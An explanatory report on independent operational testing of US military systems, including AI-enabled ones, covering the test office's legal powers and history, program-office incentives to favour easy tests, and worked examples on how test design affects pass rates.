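# Independent Operational Testing and Program-Office Incentives in the Evaluation of Military AI

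## What is operational testing, and who carries it out?

Operational testing means having the kind of people who will use a weapon or other military system try it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. The Department of Defense, in *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires that the system tested match the version to be manufactured and that the operators be "typical military users". In the United States, each military service has an organisation that carries out these tests, and since 1983 an office in the Pentagon has supervised them and reported the results to Congress.

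Developmental testing comes earlier, while the design is still changing. The program and its contractor run it to find faults and check the system against its technical specifications. Live-fire testing means shooting at a system equipped for combat to learn what happens to it and to the people in or near it. For a munition, it also means firing the munition at realistic targets. Contractors take a large part in developmental testing, but the government conducts operational and live-fire tests itself, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress.

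### One drone, from requirement to fielding

Suppose the Army wants 20,000 small reconnaissance drones whose cameras feed a machine-learned program that recognises vehicles and marks the military ones on a soldier's tablet. With control stations and spare parts, they would cost enough in this example to make the purchase a "major defense acquisition program", the legal class for the most expensive weapons. GAO found in 2025 that the expected time to deliver a first usable capability averaged about 12 years across 79 such programs.

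Army leaders first set a requirement for what the drone must do, such as spot vehicles from a kilometre away and classify at least 90 percent of them correctly. The services also share a joint process for setting requirements. A new version of that process replaced the old one in January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University.

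Prototypes come next. The Army sets up a program office, which manages the drone's development and purchase and answers for its cost and schedule. The program office hires a contractor to design and build the drone. The decision to go ahead belongs instead to the "milestone decision authority", a senior official who, depending on the program, is the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition or a senior acquisition official in the service. At Milestone A, this official approves work to mature the technology. At Milestone B, according to the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), the same official formally starts the program and approves a baseline for its cost, schedule and performance. Meanwhile, the program manager brings together testers, future users and intelligence specialists to write a master plan for all the tests, with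 a budget. The program pays for the operational test out of its own funds.

During developmental testing, the contractor's engineers and government testers fly the prototypes over a range, measure how far the camera sees and how often the software is right, and report faults for repair. Meanwhile, the service test agency, which will later run the operational test, may hold smaller trials with soldiers and pre-production drones. These "operational assessments" can warn the program office of problems, but on this route they cannot replace the full test. Before the full test, the program manager has to confirm that the drone is ready.

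If the milestone decision authority approves the program at Milestone C, the factory can begin low-rate initial production. The U.S. Code defines this as the minimum quantity needed to supply drones for the operational test, establish a production base and increase output in an orderly way. If the quantity exceeds 10 percent of the planned total, here 2,000 drones, the Secretary of Defense must give reasons. The Army may therefore have hundreds of drones and a working production line before the first full operational test.

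The Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Army's service test agency, now takes over. The Navy has its Operational Test and Evaluation Force, and the Air Force has a similar centre. A service test agency reports directly to the chief of its service, not to the program manager, although both belong to the same service. The command gives the drones to an ordinary infantry company, trains the soldiers as it would train any later unit, and sends them out for perhaps two weeks against an opposing force with camouflage nets, decoys and radio jammers. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars the contractor's employees from the test, except in jobs that the Pentagon plans for them to do when the drone is in combat. A contractor that helped develop the drone also may not set the criteria for judging it, and a computer simulation alone does not count as the test.

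Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers AI testing, testers also keep an independent set of data that they never share with the developers. Otherwise, the contractor could tune the recognition software to the images used to test it.

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation ("the test office") sits above the service test agency. The president appoints its director from civilian life and the Senate confirms the appointment, under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The test office oversees the trial but does not normally run it. For the drone, the director approves the test plan in writing beforehand and decides how many drones the test needs. The director's staff then analyse the data separately from the Army's testers. In a report, the director gives an opinion on whether the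 testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the drone is effective and suitable for combat. The director sends the identical report to the Secretary of Defense and the congressional committees that oversee defense.

The milestone decision authority also decides whether to start full-rate production, which means buying in quantity. That official must wait until the test office has submitted its report and the committees have received it, but section 4171 does not require the report to be favourable. A drone with a damning report can still go into mass production if the official thinks the need is urgent or the faults are easy to fix. Congress can object by withholding money.

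The Army's leaders order fielding, the delivery of drones to units that will fight with them, and they do not always have to wait for the full-rate decision. If a weapon enters operational use before that decision, the law requires the director to report as soon as practicable afterwards. Testing continues after fielding. If the contractor retrains the software on new images, the drones that soldiers are using will differ somewhat from the ones the Army tested. For this reason, the Department of Defense calls for more dynamic follow-on testing of AI-enabled systems and has program managers agree with testers in advance on what should trigger a new evaluation, such as the passage of time or a change of mission.

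### How a system can pass its specification and fail its users

A machine can meet its specification under the stated conditions and still fall well short of what soldiers need to do their job in the conditions they face, even when nobody has cheated and nothing has broken.

The drone is required to classify 90 percent of vehicles correctly. On the developmental range, the testers park 100 armoured vehicles and 100 civilian cars and trucks. The software correctly flags 90 of the armoured vehicles as military and wrongly flags 5 of the civilian ones. It passes because it has classified 185 of 200 vehicles correctly, or 92.5 percent. Of the 95 vehicles it flags, 90 are military.

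Now the infantry company uses the drone to watch a road. Over a day, 400 civilian vehicles and 10 armoured ones pass. The software performs as it did on the range, catching 90 percent of the armoured vehicles and wrongly flagging 5 percent of the civilian ones. That makes 9 correct alerts and 20 false ones.

| | Developmental range | Road in the operational test |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles present | 100 | 10 |
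| Civilian vehicles present | 100 | 400 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 9 |
| False alerts | 5 | 20 |
| Vehicles classified correctly (accuracy) | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| Alerts that are right (precision) | 94.7% | 31.0% |

By the measure in the specification, the drone did slightly better on the road. But it was close to useless to the soldiers, because more than two-thirds of its alerts pointed at civilian cars. They will either ignore the alerts or, worse, believe them. The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector that looks for something rare. A better specification would also have set a target for precision, and a careful developmental tester might have caught the problem. Both depend on someone thinking of the road, however, while operational testing requires testers to try the drone there. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group Project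 On Government Oversight (POGO), similarly argues that meeting technical specifications does not establish whether a weapon will be useful in combat.

### The three verdicts

An operational test leads to a verdict on whether the system is effective, suitable and survivable. A system can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

"Effective" means that the system accomplishes the mission. The Department of Defense applies the term to "the unit equipped with the system", so testers judge the infantry company with its drones, not the camera or software alone. If the company finds no more enemy vehicles with the drones than with binoculars, the drone is not effective, regardless of its accuracy score.

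A system is suitable if troops can keep it working in the field. Testers look at its reliability, maintenance, transport, safety and training, and at how many people it needs. Suppose the drone finds vehicles very well, but dust jams the camera mount after six hours of flying and only the contractor's technicians can replace the mount. If half the drones are grounded by the third day, the drone is effective but not suitable.

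The last verdict, survivable, concerns whether the system and its crew can withstand attack, including jamming and hacking as well as gunfire, and carry on. The drone might fail here even if nothing hits it, because its radio signal could let the enemy locate and shell its operators. Much of the evidence comes from live-fire tests, which, according to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, mainly emphasize vulnerability with respect to casualties among users. For weapons, the Pentagon also assesses lethality, the damage they do to a target.

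An adverse finding is a judgement that a system is not effective, not suitable or not survivable, or that the testing was inadequate, which leaves those questions open. Officials override the test when they buy or field a system despite an adverse finding, or before the test that could have produced one.

### The oversight list and the faster routes

The test office supervises operational or live-fire testing only for programs on its oversight list. The list includes all major programs, plus others that the director adds because of their cost, importance in combat or congressional interest. By POGO's count, the office cut the number of programs under its oversight for operational testing from 251 to 152 in the summer of 2025. For programs not on the list, the milestone decision authority approves the test strategy instead.

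The drone above took the traditional route. In 2015, Congress created a faster one, called the middle tier of acquisition (or middle-tier pathway), for prototypes that a service wants quickly and products nearly ready to field. Programs on this pathway are exempt from many steps required of major programs, and they hold an "operational demonstration" instead of the initial operational test. The Department of Defense wants that demonstration to be as thorough as the full test if the product will go straight into service, but accepts a preliminary evaluation if the program will move to another pathway first.

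In December 2025 Congress created another route in section 218 of Public Law 119-60, under which some programs do not need an initial operational test. The exemption covers programs that the Secretary of Defense designates and new programs for software and certain related hardware. The services instead gather test data throughout the program. The test office may see all of the data for programs it oversees, but it may not require that it approve the tests beforehand. If the Army started a program for a vehicle-recognition drone today, it might well qualify.

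### What "AI-enabled" and "autonomous" mean

The Department of Defense defines an AI-enabled system as any system, software or tool that operates wholly or partly using AI, which is broad enough to include a program that sorts office mail. For questions about testing, it is more useful to limit the term to military systems in which a machine-learned component performs a function that matters to the mission. The drone qualifies because its software learned to recognise vehicles from labelled pictures instead of following rules written by an engineer. Learning from labelled examples, called supervised learning, is the main subject of the Pentagon's test manual for AI. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

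An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The reconnaissance drone is not one, since it carries no weapon and a soldier decides what to do about each alert. It would become one if the Army fitted it with an explosive charge and let it dive on whatever it had classified as a tank, even though a soldier had launched it. Autonomy does not require machine learning, so a ship's gun that opens fire on incoming missiles by fixed, hand-coded rules is also an autonomous weapon system.

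## Why would a program office prefer an easy test?

A program office needs the milestone decision authority to approve its program's next stage and Congress to fund it every year, and test results affect both decisions. A hard test that uncovers a fault may save soldiers from encountering it in combat, but it can also leave the program office with a smaller budget and a missed milestone. An easy test is less likely to cause these problems for the office.

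GAO's *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000) describes these pressures. The auditors studied four weapon programs and visited five companies with strong product-development records. In the weapon programs, tests had become "scorecards" that officials used to judge whether a program was ready for its next phase or instalment of money. Jacques Gansler, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, had written before taking office that defense programs treated testing as a final exam, and that under those conditions "the less testing the better".

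### Promises and yearly budgets

The pressure begins before there is anything to test. A proposed weapon competes with other proposals, so its sponsors gain by promising much better performance at a cost that fits the available budget. Early estimates are uncertain enough to let sponsors do this. GAO's testimony *Defense Acquisition* (2000) described built-in incentives to start programs too early, exaggerate what the weapons will do, and understate their cost and risk.

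*Defense Acquisition Reform, 1960–2009* (Fox, 2011) cites a 1970 study which found that competition for survival led Pentagon and contractor staff to give less than candid forecasts. It also summarises a 2006 Pentagon review that called the problem a "conspiracy of hope". The problem persists. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the middle-tier pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, although the pathway should take only five years. GAO also doubted the final delivery dates of some major programs because they had postponed intermediate milestones without moving those dates.

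This optimism also shapes the test plan. The F-22 fighter program planned for a software error rate of 15 percent, although two earlier aircraft had rates of 60 and 100 percent. A schedule based on such a low estimate leaves little time for repairs, so almost any fault that testers find causes a delay that the program office has to explain.

Approval does not secure a program's funding either, because the program has to compete for money again in every budget cycle. GAO observed that a manager can then be better off not knowing about a problem. If nobody has flown the reconnaissance drone from the earlier example in dust, the program office can honestly tell Congress that it expects the camera mount to cope, but it can't say that after a failed dust test. Pausing to fix the mount may also hurt the program, since Fox notes that programs suffer when they fail to spend the money they already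 have.

Yet the programs GAO had reviewed were rarely canceled. A bad test usually brought them more time and money. When the DarkStar surveillance drone crashed after its managers had cut corners on testing, its budget doubled from $106 million to $212 million, although the Pentagon did eventually cancel it. The timing of bad news therefore seems to matter a good deal. Early on, when little money is committed and rivals are waiting, a fault can end a program. Years later, the same fault may bring extra funds because too much depends on the weapon. A manager who puts off a difficult test is therefore not necessarily foolish, even though the repair will cost more.

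### Short postings

According to Fox, the services move military acquisition managers every two or three years, while their programs often take ten years or more. A program could easily have four or five managers. Suppose the second manager skips a test of the drone's camera mount to stay on schedule. Five years later, under the fourth manager, the mount jams in the operational test. Had the second manager insisted on the earlier test, the delay would have gone on that manager's record, and a later manager would have benefited from the smooth operational test.

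Officers cannot easily solve this by staying in one post, because they need many different postings to win promotion. They can also show a promotion board a milestone reached on time more easily than a disaster they prevented. Fox complains that managers who handle crises well get high ratings, even though earlier action could often have prevented the crisis. In 1964, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told Congress that a program manager should earn rewards for "prompt and analytical disclosure of his problems" as well as for successes. In 2000, GAO still found few rewards for discovering problems early.

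Some officers also have a second career in mind, since many retire from the military at 45 or 50 and the defense industry is an obvious place to go. The hope of a job there gives an officer less reason to fight the contractor over a harder test, even if it doesn't corrupt the officer's judgement. Money is probably not the main motive while they are in government. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon, found that program managers respond to challenging work, a sense of accomplishment and opportunities to advance, and that public employees generally rank financial rewards low.

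### When production starts before testing ends

The drone's factory will already be running when the infantry company begins its operational test. If the test shows that the camera mount jams, the Army has to repair the hundreds of drones it owns and either keep paying for an idle production line or break its contract. The Army faced a similar choice in the 1990s, after it signed a five-year contract for truck trailers without first testing the design. GAO reported that breaking the contract to redesign the trailer would probably raise each trailer's price by about 50 percent.

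Officials may be reluctant to admit that past spending was wasted, but early production also changes future costs. Even an official who ignores everything already spent may find it cheaper to accept a flawed weapon than to stop. A test result that would have led to a redesign two years earlier now leads to a waiver or a promise of later repairs.

The contractor has even more at stake. IDA (2013) describes production profits as "prizes" that companies compete for when they bid to develop a weapon. The winner usually becomes the only supplier and earns those profits with each lot until production ends. IDA stresses in a separate paper that this requires no improper conduct. The only real competition took place years before the government negotiated the production prices.

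The arrangement gives the contractor a strong reason to build what the government wants, as long as the government can credibly withhold later lots. But in practice the contractor has to satisfy whatever evidence the government uses to judge the weapon, and if that evidence is an easy test, the contractor can win the later lots by passing it. Fox adds that contractors encourage the overlap between development and production, because a service that has begun buying before it finishes testing can hardly switch to another manufacturer.

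According to POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015), industry wrote much of the proposed legislation that would have made the test office consider cost and schedule before requiring more realistic tests. POGO campaigns for strict testing, so this is one side's account.

Service chiefs want the weapon in their units, often for good reasons. Fox calculates that eight years can pass between the first planning for a weapon and spending on its production, and that wait can make them impatient. A bad test also threatens a chief's other plans because, as GAO found, the money to fix one program often comes from others. The chief also stands above both the program office and the service test agency. In *Senate Hearing 114-394*, held during the Congress of 2015 and 2016, one speaker complained that nobody in defense acquisition was ever held accountable for its failures,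 and pointed to a new law that gave the services more authority over their programs and the chiefs a larger role. The law may well make it clearer whom to blame, but it also gives the chiefs a larger personal stake in good results.

*Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process* (Rogerson 1994) analyses weapons buying as a response to incentive problems, some between the government and defense firms and others inside the government. Testing involves both kinds. Congress and the Pentagon's leaders pay for the drone, but the contractor and the program office know far more about how well it works, and both want the purchase to continue. An operational test lets Congress and the Pentagon's leaders find out for themselves, which makes it valuable to them and a threat to the program office.

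### Why some companies want hard tests

GAO visited AT&T, Boeing, DuPont, Intel and General Electric's aircraft-engine business. Like weapon programs, these companies were under time pressure. DuPont estimated that a two-year delay could cost it about $100 million on a single project. Both the companies and the Pentagon also kept testing organisations separate from the people managing development. Neither time pressure nor the separation of testers can therefore explain why the companies sought out faults that weapon programs preferred to avoid.

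GAO explained that the companies had made bad news useful to the person who received it. They committed money to the whole development at the start, so one failed test did not endanger the product. They also paid for their own mistakes. Intel spent about $500 million replacing a flawed Pentium processor, then began encouraging its testers to hunt for bugs and asking them, instead of the designers, whether a design was ready to be made in silicon. DuPont came to regard a test as a failure only if it produced no useful information, and it often rewarded teams for showing that the company should stop funding their project. Boeing, whose managers called test problems "gems to be mined", cut changes, errors and rework by more than 60 percent on its 777-200 airliner.

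GAO picked these companies because they were successful, and it relied heavily on what they said about themselves, so we cannot infer from the comparison how an ordinary company behaves. The Pentagon also cannot copy everything these companies do. An airline that dislikes one aircraft can buy another, while an infantry unit has to use the drone the Army gives it. The comparison is still useful because the government can control one of the differences, which is how closely it ties test results to the next payment.

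To weaken the link between tests and funding, GAO recommended in a draft that the Pentagon not schedule a major test in the same budget year as a major funding decision. The Pentagon refused, saying this would raise costs and delay deliveries. GAO then settled for asking that weapons demonstrate a specified level of maturity before major approvals.

A quarter of a century later, GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the methods of leading companies and found much the same gap. The companies bring testers in at the start, test in repeated cycles and collect users' opinions throughout. Pentagon policies largely omitted these practices for traditional major programs and the middle-tier pathway, which together account for most spending on weapons. Officials at nearly half of the programs GAO reviewed had not asked testers for advice while writing the acquisition strategy, the overall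 plan for developing and buying the weapon. Navy testers said managers had no incentive to approach them early because many programs preferred to delay testing while they dealt with other problems. GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon and the services agreed at least partly with 12, but GAO still listed all 13 as open in March 2026.

### How to make a test easier without lying

A program office can make a test easier without falsifying anything. It can ask for fewer trials, which saves money and makes the result depend more on chance. It can test in good weather, against cooperative targets, or without the equipment needed for a realistic trial. An older GAO review counted 27 cases in which test resources were limited or missing. For example, F/A-18 testers could not judge how radar-warning and countermeasures equipment affected the aircraft's chances of survival because they lacked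 that equipment.

Using expert operators also makes a test easier. In developmental tests of a Navy missile, crews knew the weapon so well that they could work around its faults, such as frozen video. Before one test, the ground crew heated the target area to help the missile's heat-sensing seeker. GAO reported that only 5 of 11 firings succeeded when ordinary Navy crews took over for the operational test. Because operational tests use ordinary troops, expert operators help mainly in the earlier trials that officials use to decide whether a weapon is ready for operational testing.

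The office can also ask for a looser requirement. The drone might have to classify 80 percent of vehicles correctly instead of 90, or reach 90 percent only in daylight. Loosening a requirement can be sensible, and GAO lists overly prescriptive requirements among the causes of delay. It looks worse if the change comes just after a disappointing trial. The office can also postpone the test and hold a demonstration in the meantime, which shows progress but has no pass mark.

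These choices can let an inadequate weapon pass. Suppose a missile must hit its target 80 percent of the time but hits only 60 percent of the time in combat conditions. The testers fire five shots and require at least four hits. If the shots are independent, the chance of exactly four hits is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or 25.9 percent, since any one of the five shots could be the miss. The chance of five hits is 0.6⁵, or 7.8 percent. The missile therefore passes about 34 percent of the time.

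Suppose a missile hits its target about 60 percent of the time in combat. If a test under combat conditions requires at least 16 hits in 20 shots, the missile has only a 5 percent chance of passing. If the program office obtains clear weather and an expert crew, and these raise the hit rate during the test to 80 percent, the chance of passing rises to 63 percent, though the missile is no better in combat than before.

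| Hit rate in test conditions | Chance of passing with 5 shots (at least 4 hits) | Chance of passing with 20 shots (at least 16 hits) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34% | 5% |
| 80% | 74% | 63% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% |

Loosening the requirement has a smaller effect in this example. If the pass mark for 20 shots falls to 14 hits, or 70 percent, the missile passes 25 percent of the time in combat conditions. The testers count the hits honestly in every case. Someone who reads only that the missile hit 16 times out of 20 cannot tell whether it is a good weapon or a poor one that happened to do well.

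In the bottom row of the table, a missile that hits 90 percent of the time does slightly better in the longer test, so a program office that is confident of a comfortable margin has no reason to fear more shots. An office with doubts has a strong reason to prefer the five-shot test. Even a missile that exactly meets the 80 percent requirement fails the 20-shot test 37 percent of the time, so a manager who correctly believes the weapon is good enough could still dread the test.

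### Honest managers and cautious testers

Even honest managers may run easy tests. Fox severely criticizes their lack of training but also describes them as intelligent, hardworking people who want good weapons at a reasonable cost. They often work within limits that others have set. The Pentagon gave DarkStar's managers two years and $106 million, and they told GAO that these constraints forced them to overrule the testers' concerns. A manager can defend dropping a few shots to save money, or waiting for a clear day so that the cameras can film, but together such choices may produce a test that hardly any weapon could fail.

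Testers have their own incentives, which often push the other way. People will ask who tested a bad weapon if it passes and soldiers die, but few will blame the testers if a good weapon arrives a year late because they wanted more trials, since that harm is harder to see. A tester worried about blame will therefore tend to ask for too much testing, or for the kind that is easiest to defend. One program manager told GAO that testers had insisted on testing against requirements that the weapon's users had already backed away from, because the regulations supported it. GAO used the term "hollow testing" for tests that satisfy the rules but from which nobody learns anything, and noted that such tests could suit both the manager and the tester.

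Program offices and testers can also make each other more cautious. A 1999 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that some program offices kept testers away to retain control of early results, and some testers stayed away because they feared losing their independence. More recently, Air Force officials told GAO that testers had not usually shared their findings until the final report was signed, which delayed repairs.

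The missile example shows why the two sides can sincerely disagree about how long a test should be. The testers would need around 60 shots and a pass mark of 43 hits to pass a missile with an 80 percent hit rate about 96 percent of the time, and one with a 60 percent hit rate only about 4 percent of the time. That test is fairer to a good missile than the 20-shot test and just as hard on a bad one, but at $1 million a shot it costs $40 million more. The program pays for the shots, so the testers give up nothing by asking for more of them. However, Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers depend on programs for the money to buy digital tools and other test equipment, so a tester who wants a harder test may have to ask the program manager to pay for the equipment it requires.

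## How did testing become independent, and what can the test office do?

In July 1969, President Richard Nixon and his Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, gave a panel of outsiders a year to examine how the Pentagon managed itself. The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's *Report to the President and the Secretary of Defense* (1970) has only about four pages on operational testing, but much of today's system grew out of them.

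The panel thought developmental testing worked well enough, but it criticised operational testing. Nobody above the individual services was responsible for overseeing it, which the panel called the "most glaring deficiency", and each service organised it differently.

In the Army, the command that developed weapons also tested them, through one of its own branches. According to the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's *Staff Report on Operational Test and Evaluation* (1970), the Army's position was that its testers had enough integrity to stay objective. In the Air Force, the combat commands that would use a weapon ran the most realistic tests, but they lacked the people and facilities to do this well. The Navy already had a separate test organisation of about 1,400 people that reported to the head of the service, and the panel's staff thought this arrangement worked best. Despite this independence,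 the Navy relied so heavily on the judgement of experienced officers that its tests produced few hard data.

The Pentagon had set up a central office for operational testing in 1966, inside the directorate in charge of weapon development, but service testers sometimes did not know it existed. In 1968 the deputy secretary of defense suggested a small joint test agency. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, replied that the services and other bodies could already do the work. The panel's staff flatly denied this. No agency could say how much the Pentagon spent on operational testing, because the money came from several budget categories and the services could divert it to other uses.

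The panel recommended an assistant secretary for testing, a separate budget category, and a Defense Test Agency that would oversee the services' tests and run some of its own.

### The service test agencies

David Packard, Laird's deputy, moved quickly but did not go as far. In February 1971 he ordered each service to put operational testing in an organisation "separate and distinct from the developing command" that reported to the service chief. The services had until the end of June to comply, as Hutchison recounts in *The Original Director for Test and Evaluation* (2014). Today's service test agencies follow this model. The order separated the Army's testers from the command that developed its weapons but left them under a chief who might badly want those weapons.

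Packard also created a deputy director for test and evaluation in the Pentagon, who reviewed the services' test plans and made an independent recommendation when a weapon came up for production. This official worked under the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, then the Pentagon's chief acquisition official. The arrangement put evaluation under development, although the panel had warned that doing so, or combining the two, "seriously jeopardized" objectivity. Hutchison, a Pentagon official for developmental testing, doubts that any of the deputy directors felt compromised, but many in Congress thought the position created a conflict of interest regardless of who held it.

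### The argument over the 1983 law

Senator William Roth, a Republican from Delaware, argued for a new test office at a hearing in June 1983. Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019) reprints part of his opening statement. Roth complained that contractors' skilled technicians sometimes ran operational tests in place of ordinary soldiers, and that testers lacked equipment to imitate Soviet weapons. The testing director also did not directly control test funds and had to go through the under secretary who bought the weapons. Roth was most bothered that a weapon program "creates a momentum of its own", because contractors' profits and officials' reputations come to depend on it. He accepted that haste had benefits, provided that someone independent checked the weapon.

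GAO backed the bill. It had found that the Pentagon's data sheets to Congress on tests left out results, conclusions and weaknesses. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (Asman, 1983), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quoted a congressional staffer who compared the Pentagon to students who write and grade their own exams.

Pentagon leaders and the defense industry objected vehemently, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*. Critics feared that the office would add a layer of bureaucracy and lengthen a process that already took too long. Asman replied that it would delay only weapons that did not work. This is too optimistic, since a good weapon also has to wait for its test and may fail it by bad luck, like the missile in the earlier example. Roth argued more convincingly that an independent check was worth some delay.

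The Senate approved the office on 14 July 1983 by 91 votes to 5, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Republicans Roth and Nancy Kassebaum and Democrat David Pryor had led the effort. Senators may have been less enthusiastic than the margin suggests. Aviation Week's *A Bad Idea for Testing* (1983), an editorial against the plan, said Senate leaders had accepted it as a compromise while trying to pass the defense bill and save funding for the MX nuclear missile.

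The office opened that November without a director. According to *They Only Say No*, a Washington Examiner article hostile to the office, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger took more than a year to appoint a director and then chose Jack Krings, a former test pilot for the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas.

In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the test office promoted unnecessary oversight, demanded too much detail in reports, limited the services' discretion and kept contractors out of tests where the services needed them. The next year, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's authority. GAO opposed the changes because they addressed "perceived rather than documented problems" (*Test and Evaluation*, 1997), and Congress did not adopt them. In December 1995 Pryor warned the Senate that negotiators on that year's defense bill were considering repealing the 1983 law (Congressional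 Record, 1995), but the office survived.

### What the law lets the office do

Most of the office's powers come from three sections of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Section 139 creates the director's post, section 4171 governs operational tests, and section 4172 governs live-fire tests.

Under section 139, the president must choose the director "without regard to political affiliation". Heritage had wanted a fixed term, but Congress did not provide one. The president can therefore remove the director at any time, but must tell both houses why. The director may advise on developmental testing but may not take responsibility for it, so the director never has to judge a test program that the office itself ran.

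The office's most useful power is probably its power to approve test plans and the money set aside for them, because it uses this power before anyone knows the result. In the 1990s, for example, the office insisted that the Air Force try a mass parachute drop from its new C-17 transport aircraft before full-rate production, although the Air Force wanted to do this later. According to GAO, the tests showed that turbulence behind aircraft flying in close formation could make parachutes swing, partly deflate or collapse.

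The services must promptly give the director their operational test results. To check what they report, the director can see any Pentagon records and data the director considers necessary, including the data behind computer simulations. The director can also send observers to watch the preparations and the test.

The rule that full-rate production must wait for the director's report dates from the 1983 law. The panel's staff had doubted that operational tests could finish in time to inform a decision to start production, since testers usually need weapons built much like the final version. Congress therefore allowed low-rate production to begin first. GAO pointed out in 1997 that the office did not have to report before weapons were fielded. In 2006 Congress required it to report on weapons that enter service early, though troops can still receive a weapon before the report.

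The director's annual report is due by 31 January. It must list departures from approved test plans and comment on whether test ranges and funding are adequate. If the report is classified or restricted, Congress must also receive a version that is neither. The service secretaries can comment on a draft, but if they miss the deadline, the director can issue the report without their comments.

Congress responded to Roth's complaint about contractors with the 1986 ban on their employees, and added the exception for combat jobs the next year. Section 4171 also bars the director from hiring advisers who have worked on the system under test. The director can waive this rule in writing, but the Pentagon's inspector general reviews every waiver.

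Live-fire testing also became a legal requirement in 1986, amid a dispute over how the Army had tested its Bradley armoured vehicle. Section 4172 requires the tests early enough for engineers to correct the design before production grows. It covers major systems with features that protect their users in combat, along with missiles and large munitions programs. The reconnaissance drone might not need these tests because nobody rides in it, unless the Secretary of Defense chose to include it. The Secretary can waive the full tests as "unreasonably expensive and impractical" but must tell Congress how the Pentagon will judge the weapon instead. The president can suspend the section in war or mobilisation. The director monitors live-fire testing, but the Secretary is responsible for the report on it.

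### What the office cannot do

The director cannot veto production. The Secretary of Defense, not the director, cancelled the Army's Sergeant York air-defense gun in 1985 after it performed badly in tests. The director can delay full-rate production by refusing to approve a weak test plan, but only until the report is submitted. GAO concluded in 1997 that the office could reduce the risk of inadequate testing, but could not ensure that only proven weapons reached full-rate production or that weapons in the field were safe and effective. Service officials also argued that the director had no independent authority to require and approve further tests once full-rate production had begun. This matters because repairs promised after a bad report often arrive only at that stage.

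The office also depends on the services for the troops and equipment in a test. If the Army has no jammers like those of a likely enemy, the director can call the test inadequate and recommend that the Secretary pay for some, but cannot make the Army buy them.

The office depends on the Secretary of Defense for its staff and money, and the Secretary cut its staff in 2025. In December of that year, Congress required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its work. It also let the director hire federally funded research centres to help plan tests, analyse data and draft reports, and told the Secretary to fund those contracts. The law sets no minimum staff or budget, so the Secretary and the director could disagree about what is enough.

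### Four kinds of independence

An "independent" tester may be one that answers to someone other than the developer, controls its own money, can obtain data without the developer's permission, or can publish findings that its superiors dislike. The three statutes protect the test office much better than they protect the service test agencies, which are separate mainly because of Pentagon policy.

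| Independence of | Does the law secure it for the test office? | Does the law secure it for service test agencies? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Yes, from acquisition officials | No, Pentagon policy places them under the service chief |
| Budget | Partly, through a separate statement in the president's budget and the 2025 duty to request enough | No, and programs pay for their own tests |
| Data | Yes, for records in the Pentagon | No general right to a program's records |
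| Publication | Yes, to Congress | No, their results go to the service and the director |

The test office's reporting line is less direct than it once was. The law used to say that the director reported to the Secretary "personally". According to the amendment history in the U.S. Code, Congress deleted that sentence in 1993 and a year later gave the director the right to communicate views to the Secretary and deputy secretary without anyone's approval. That right is valuable, but it is weaker than reporting directly to the Secretary. The December 2025 law also required the director to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. A director could read this as a duty to test promptly, but a Secretary in a hurry might read it as a duty not to obstruct acquisition.

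The 1970 panel recommended a separate budget for testing that the services could not divert. Congress did nearly the opposite in section 4171, which makes each program pay for its own operational test. Acquisition Talk favours a general fund for testing, under which a program manager could no longer save money by cutting shots from a test. But the manager would also have less reason to resist excessive requests from testers, so someone else would have to decide when a test was long enough.

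The director's right to data covers only records "in the Department of Defense", a limit that could matter for AI-enabled systems. If the drone's contractor has kept the images used to train its software, the director may have no clear right to them under this section. The program office could close this gap by requiring the images in the contract, but it has to do so before it signs.

The law protects the test office best when it reports its findings. The Secretary can attach comments to the director's report on a weapon but cannot change the report that Congress reads. A 2017 law also lets the services send Congress their own response to the annual report within 45 days. The public is guaranteed less access, because the law requires an unrestricted version of the annual report but not of the report on each weapon. The full findings on a particular system may therefore reach only the congressional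 committees.

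## When did adverse test results stop or change a weapon?

Because the director cannot veto production, a bad test result changes a weapon only if someone who controls the money or the design acts on it. In response to bad results, officials cancelled the Army's Sergeant York air-defense gun and had three other systems redesigned: the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle and IVAS headset, and the Marine Corps' V-22 Osprey aircraft.

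### The Sergeant York gun

The Army wanted the Sergeant York, also called DIVAD, to travel with its tanks and protect them from Soviet helicopters and low-flying jets. The gun carried two 40-millimetre cannons on an old tank chassis, with a radar to find targets and a computer to aim. According to *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984), a hostile article in Washington Monthly, the crew of three would do little more than switch it on and pull the trigger when the computer signalled.

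The Army planned to buy 614 Sergeant York guns for about $4 billion and field the first within six and a half years, when comparable Army weapons had taken about 12. To move this fast, it left most realistic testing until after production had begun. The contractor, Ford Aerospace, had agreed to fixed prices for three yearly batches. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) explains that the order dates depended on the calendar and not on how well the gun performed. To keep these prices, Army officials ordered 146 guns in the first two batches even though the prototypes kept breaking down.

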